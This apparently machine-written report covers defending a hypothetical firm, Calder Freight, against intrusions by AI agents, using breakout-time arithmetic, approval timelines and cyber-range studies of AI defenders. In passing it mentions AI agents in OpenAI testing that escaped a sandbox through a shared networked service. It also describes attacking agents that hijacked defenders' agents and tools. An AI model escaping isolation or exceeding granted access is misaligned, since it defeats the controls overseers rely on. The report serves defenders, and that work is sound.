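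Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic failure of isolation, because every agent could reach a shared component with network access. Horatau notes that browser designers assume an intruder will eventually escape a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted software) and limit what happens next. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's design, but the agents' ability mattered too. A shared service that was safe enough for ordinary test software was not safe enough for agents that found new flaws after OpenAI had closed the old ones.

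### Is identity now the boundary?

Many security people argue that identity matters more than the network's layout, and recent cases support this view. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means, including exposed credentials. An ordinary firewall would not block an agent that presents a valid credential over a permitted connection.

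The argument is strongest for cloud services, many of which accept requests from anywhere. Dividing Calder's office network into a hundred segments would not hinder an intruder who has a valid key to its cloud storage. Better control of stored credentials would probably have done more against the Marimo intrusion than another firewall.

Others think segmentation is still worth having, even if it can't stop every agent. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that NCSC doesn't think AI makes established security practices obsolete. NCSC thinks AI leaves less room for error in organisations that neglect the basics, and says none of the weaknesses in the attacks it described were new. Even after its own isolation failed, OpenAI recommends segmentation, together with least privilege and strong authentication, as long as nobody assumes that any one control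 is fully robust.

An agent on a divided network has fewer machines to examine and fewer weak ones to choose from. Even if the agent captures the shared server in half of all attacks, dividing the network into ten groups reduces Calder's expected losses from about 100 machines to 55. This would be a large benefit for any company that has to rebuild each captured machine by hand.

Slowing an agent with segmentation helps only if someone is watching closely enough to use the extra time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. Suppose, as a guess, that better internal boundaries tripled that to about 46 hours. Missotten and colleagues cite an industry figure that intruders in 2024 went undetected for a median of 11 days. If Calder took that long to detect the agent, it would learn of the attack about nine days after it had succeeded, even with the extra 31 hours.

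A firewall rule determines whether a request can reach a server, and the identity system determines what the server will let the sender do. An agent has to get past both unless it finds a flaw that lets it bypass one. Identity systems are also the most important shared services in most companies, since every segment depends on them. In CISA's 2023 assessment, the domain controller was both the identity system and the route across the network's boundaries.

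Calder should start by removing Dana's unnecessary rights and keeping Omar's powerful account off ordinary servers, because these changes take little effort and close a complete attack route. It should then restrict which machines can connect to the domain controllers, the update server and the backup system, and give each its own administrators where possible. It can divide the workstations into smaller segments later. This order might be wrong for a company with many old machines that it can't update, since isolating them may be the only way to protect them.

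The same reasoning applies to agents that Calder installs itself. Dana's assistant should be able to contact only the services it needs, using its own credential. If several agents need a shared file store, most should have read-only access, so that one agent can't leave instructions for the rest. OpenAI's experience suggests checking both whether an agent can reach the internet and what it could do with a convenient internal service.

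Calder can also prepare to close permitted connections in an emergency. *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (Plumb, 2026) describes guidance from CISA and allied agencies on building isolation points into operational technology, so that an organisation can contain an attack while still providing essential services. Calder might arrange for its warehouse machinery to run for a day from a saved list of orders, with no connection to the office. Cutting the connection could then contain even an agent that had taken over every account in the office domain, if Calder cut it before the agent used it.

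## Can defenders detect and stop an agent in time?

To cut a connection before an agent uses it, Calder Freight has to notice the intrusion, decide what to do and then do it, while the agent looks for its next machine. Calder wins this race if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to isolate < breakout time

The time to detect runs from the intruder's first access until a person or program identifies a problem. The time to decide covers investigating the alert and getting permission to act, and the time to isolate covers cutting off the machine or account. Breakout time runs from first access to the first lateral movement. Before breakout, Calder can end the intrusion by disconnecting Dana's laptop. Afterwards, Calder has to find every machine and credential the intruder has taken, and missing one may let the intruder start again.

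### How long defenders have

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average breakout time in criminal intrusions was 29 minutes in 2025. It describes this as a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. These figures cover all criminal intrusions, not just those involving AI agents. CrowdStrike links the acceleration to AI, but its announcement gives no separate breakout time for attackers who used it.

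A company that responds in 28 minutes would still lose many races against intruders who average 29. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder who hasn't yet broken out is equally likely to do so in any given minute. The chance that a defender who takes t minutes wins is then:

e^(−t/29)

A 28-minute response comes before breakout 38% of the time, a 15-minute response 60% and a 5-minute response 84%. Real breakout times won't exactly follow the curve behind these figures, but some will always be far below the average.

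Minor alerts can also become urgent quickly. Mandiant reports that criminals who specialise in getting into networks increasingly work directly with a second group, and sometimes hand over their access in less than 30 seconds. SecurityBrief US cites an example in which defenders' time to intervene fell from hours to 22 seconds. These figures describe hand-offs rather than lateral movement, so they aren't breakout times, but they suggest that Calder can't safely leave a minor alert until the morning.

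### One approval at two in the morning

Suppose an agent takes control of Dana's laptop at 2:00 on a Saturday morning and takes 29 minutes, the average, to break out. The analyst on duty might need a manager's permission to disconnect a machine, or the manager might have approved this in advance.

| Time | Approval needed | Approved in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 2:08 | Endpoint protection raises an alert | Endpoint protection raises an alert |
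| 2:13 | Analyst confirms the intrusion and phones the manager | Analyst confirms the intrusion and starts isolation |
| 2:15 | Analyst is waiting | Laptop is offline |
| 2:29 | Agent moves to the reporting server | – |
| 2:33 | Manager wakes up and approves | – |
| 2:35 | Laptop is offline | – |

The phone call lengthens the response from 15 minutes to 35, while instant detection would have saved only eight minutes. By 2:35 the agent is on the reporting server, where Omar's session is still open, so disconnecting the laptop no longer ends the intrusion. In the simple model above, the 20-minute wait cuts Calder's chance of winning from 60% to 30%.

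Companies can remove this delay without taking people out of the decision. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) advises them to designate staff who may carry out approved and tested containment actions during an incident, and to rehearse their response. The manager still decides when Calder may disconnect a laptop, but does so before an incident. The alert also refers defenders to Google's October report for guidance on "machine-speed intrusions".

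Decisions may take longer if attacks arrive together and alerts queue for the same few analysts. Martin reports that NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. CISA has responded to many incidents involving agent frameworks at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. People can also make the wrong decision quickly, as OpenAI's on-call staff did when they let the ExploitGym run continue after an alert.

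Advance approval wouldn't help against a 27-second breakout, because the analyst alone takes five minutes. Only an automatic response or a barrier already in place could stop that intruder. But a defender who is half an hour late may still be in time to protect the domain controllers, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours with no response team to interrupt it.

### What makes agents noticeable

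Attackers who use frameworks such as ARTEX and Cairn give up stealth for speed, according to Zorz's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). CISA advises defenders to look for large bursts of activity, disabled security tools, and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the machine. Dekel and Fakterman found that agents used standard tools but left distinct traces. The typical gap of 1.4 seconds between their commands would alone look strange in a billing clerk's account logs.

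The experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* suggest that agents may be noisy even when told to be stealthy. The researchers told their attacking agent to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but its scanning and password guessing set off thousands of alerts. They acknowledge that their defenders would probably be worse at detecting a stealthier attacker.

Speed is an imperfect clue because backup programs and software updates also produce bursts of activity. A detection rule has to distinguish an agent from Calder's nightly backup, and a company's legitimate AI agents will make this harder.

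AI can shorten the investigation too. Google Cloud says that its agents and human experts took less than two minutes to confirm an active breach at a customer during an attack spread through axios, a widely used software package. This is one success, reported by a company that sells the service, and the two minutes don't include isolating anything. At Calder, a similar speedup would shorten the analyst's five minutes but not the wait for the manager.

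### AI defenders against AI attackers

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tested whether AI defenders could detect and stop an AI attacker in time. The study came from the Spanish security company Alias Robotics, the University of Naples and a company that builds cyber ranges. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run. The defender was either another copy of Opus or alias2-mini, a smaller model that Alias Robotics designed to run on a customer's own computers. The defenders had administrator passwords and a description of the network, while the attacker started with little more than an entry point.

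The researchers first added defenders to two of the MHBench networks and kept the one-hour limit from their undefended tests. They tried an agent guarding a single machine, an agent on every machine, and one central agent with full control of all the machines. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

| Network | No defender | One machine guarded | Agent on every machine | One central agent |
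|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18–21 of 30 | 0 | 0 |

Guarding one machine did little because the attacker could use another with the same weakness. The central defensive agent stopped every attack, for as little as $1.31 per session.

However, on the larger network the defending agents achieved their perfect score by blocking so many connections that every server became unreachable. At Calder, that would lock both the intruder and the billing staff out of the billing system. The researchers counted only captured flags, not whether the company could still work, so disconnecting the whole network would have scored equally well. The defending agents also began closing weaknesses immediately, without waiting for signs of an attack, so the zero captures are weak evidence about detection.

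The team then used two commercial ranges that were more realistic: an enterprise network and a military exercise with two organisations. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker.

| Range | Defender | Machines compromised | Length of test | First detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 11 | 4 h 11 min | – |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 h 9 min | About 2 hours |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 11 | 4 h 45 min | About 20 minutes |
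| Military | None | 16 | About 48 h, over five sessions | – |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 h 53 min | 32 minutes |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 | 4 h 39 min | Never |

On the military range, Opus detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. Those 48 minutes would be too slow against an average criminal intruder, but were fast enough here because the attacker was still outside, facing firewall rules the defender had added during its head start. When alias2-mini defended, it never noticed the attacker and put firewall rules on the wrong machine, but the range's strong passwords and limits on repeated sign-ins kept the attacker out.

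The comparison with the undefended military range also overstates the defenders' effect, because the undefended attacker had far more time. It compromised only three machines in its first session, which lasted just over four hours. The fairest comparison for alias2-mini's run of similar length is therefore three machines, rather than 16, against none.

On the enterprise range, Opus replaced every password in the domain, and the attack took nearly three times as long. The attacker still took over the domain because Opus had left default passwords on the monitoring system, whose logs contained the new domain passwords. The smaller model detected the attacker much sooner, but it replaced no passwords and accidentally locked itself out four hours in. Detecting the attacker early made no difference to how many machines it saved.

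*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that defenders reduced attackers' success *to* 0–55%, as does Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) describes the same work as reducing success *by* 0–55%, but the original wording fits the data. The 55% appears to come from the attacker taking six enterprise machines against Opus, compared with 11 without a defender. That is a reduction of 45%, and the reduction was 100% where the attacker got nothing.

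Even the correct version leaves out the defenders' worst results. When an agent guarded only one machine, the attacker still captured 60–70% of the flags. On the enterprise range, alias2-mini saved no machines, so the defenders' measured effect varied from complete prevention to none.

Each defended combination on the commercial ranges also ran only once, but *Synthetic APTs* adds 20 runs on an enterprise range and a military range from the same supplier. Opus 4.6 imitated five known hacking groups, and each imitation faced both defender models on both ranges. All ten enterprise runs ended in compromise, with 2 to 12 machines lost, while all ten military runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The network seems to have mattered more than the choice of defender. Runs lasted about six hours, which may have been too short for the harder military range, although Balassone and colleagues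 say the attackers there had begun repeating themselves well before the end.

### Decoys, new credentials and temporary permissions

Calder can plant decoy accounts, files and servers, like the honeypots that agents repeatedly triggered in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Nobody at Calder has a reason to use a decoy, so an alert from one is much less likely to be a false alarm than an alert about unusual speed.

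Decoys should work best against an agent that tries everything it finds. If 5% of Calder's accounts are decoys and an agent picks accounts at random, it has a 40% chance of touching a decoy by its tenth account and an 87% chance by its fortieth. An agent that tries only one carefully chosen account would probably avoid them. The number of decoys that agents trigger doesn't show how much damage the alerts prevent, since that depends on how quickly someone responds.

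Replacing credentials makes the ones an intruder has already stolen useless. The best measurement of the effect here comes from the enterprise experiment, where the attack lasted 12 hours instead of four and reached six machines instead of 11. But Opus also changed firewall rules and removed an account's administrator rights, so the new passwords may not explain the whole difference.

If the intruder still controls a machine Omar uses, Calder should isolate that machine before changing his password, because the intruder may steal the new one. Calder also has to replace keys and end open sessions. CISA recommends keeping logs on a separate system that defenders protect from tampering, which might have saved Opus from losing the new passwords. Replacing credentials can also interrupt work. For example, backups will stop if Calder replaces the key its old backup script uses without updating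 the script.

Short-lived permissions limit the damage an agent can do before anyone detects it. Suppose Omar's administrator rights are active for only one two-hour period each week, and an agent breaks in at a random time. The chance that the rights are active when it arrives is 1.2%. If the agent stays for 15.4 hours, the chance that they are active at some point during its stay rises to about 10%, and if it stays for a week, they certainly will be. Temporary rights therefore protect Calder much better when it also removes intruders quickly.

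Expiring credentials work similarly. If the cloud credential stolen in the Marimo intrusion had expired after 30 minutes, it would have been useless by the time the intruder tried it in AWS. The intruder might have returned for a new one, but that would have given the victim another chance to notice.

### The cost of a false alarm

Automatic isolation removes almost all of the decision time, but it also disconnects machines that were flagged by mistake. Suppose Calder has 700 laptops and servers, and its detection software wrongly flags one machine in a thousand each day. Calder would disconnect about 256 uncompromised machines a year. If it suffered one real intrusion that year, more than 99% of its isolations would be errors.

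That could still be worthwhile for laptops. If each mistake stops one person from working for an hour, Calder loses about 256 hours a year, probably much less than it would spend rebuilding its network after an intrusion. A single mistake involving the domain controllers could stop 600 people from working for an hour, which is more lost time than a year of laptop mistakes. Someone who learned how the system worked might also set off false alarms to disrupt the company.

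Calder should therefore disconnect laptops automatically and use narrower measures on important servers, such as ending one suspicious session or blocking one connection. A person can decide whether to take the whole server offline. The response will be slower on these servers, where an intruder can do the most harm, so Calder needs someone available at night with the authority to act.

These trade-offs are part of why defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems." An attacker mainly has to make the attack work, while Calder's security team has to persuade the billing department to accept an occasional lost hour, and somebody has to take the blame when the system disconnects the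 wrong server. Martin reports that Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep pace.

### Defenders' agents as targets

A defending agent may need access to every machine it protects, which makes it an attractive target. The central agent in the MHBench tests had full control of the network. An intruder who took it over would gain at least as much as one who took over the shared update server in the 9 + 91q example.

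The experiments support this objection. In one early run, the attacker shared a computer with the defender, found administrator passwords in the defender's instructions and used them to get around the defences. The researchers then put the agents on separate machines. But in eight of the ten enterprise runs that Balassone and colleagues describe, attackers took over the defenders' own tool for managing machines and used it to control the network.

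*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC recommends sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents. Calder can follow this advice by giving a defensive agent permission only to disconnect a laptop for an hour. An intruder who hijacked that agent could cause an outage but couldn't use its permissions to read the payroll or reset Omar's password.

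Such an agent couldn't replace passwords across the domain, though, and replacing them may be what slowed the attacker on the enterprise range. Calder could have the agent isolate the laptop immediately and prepare the password changes for an administrator to start. Waiting for the administrator would add a few minutes to the response, but the laptop would already be offline.
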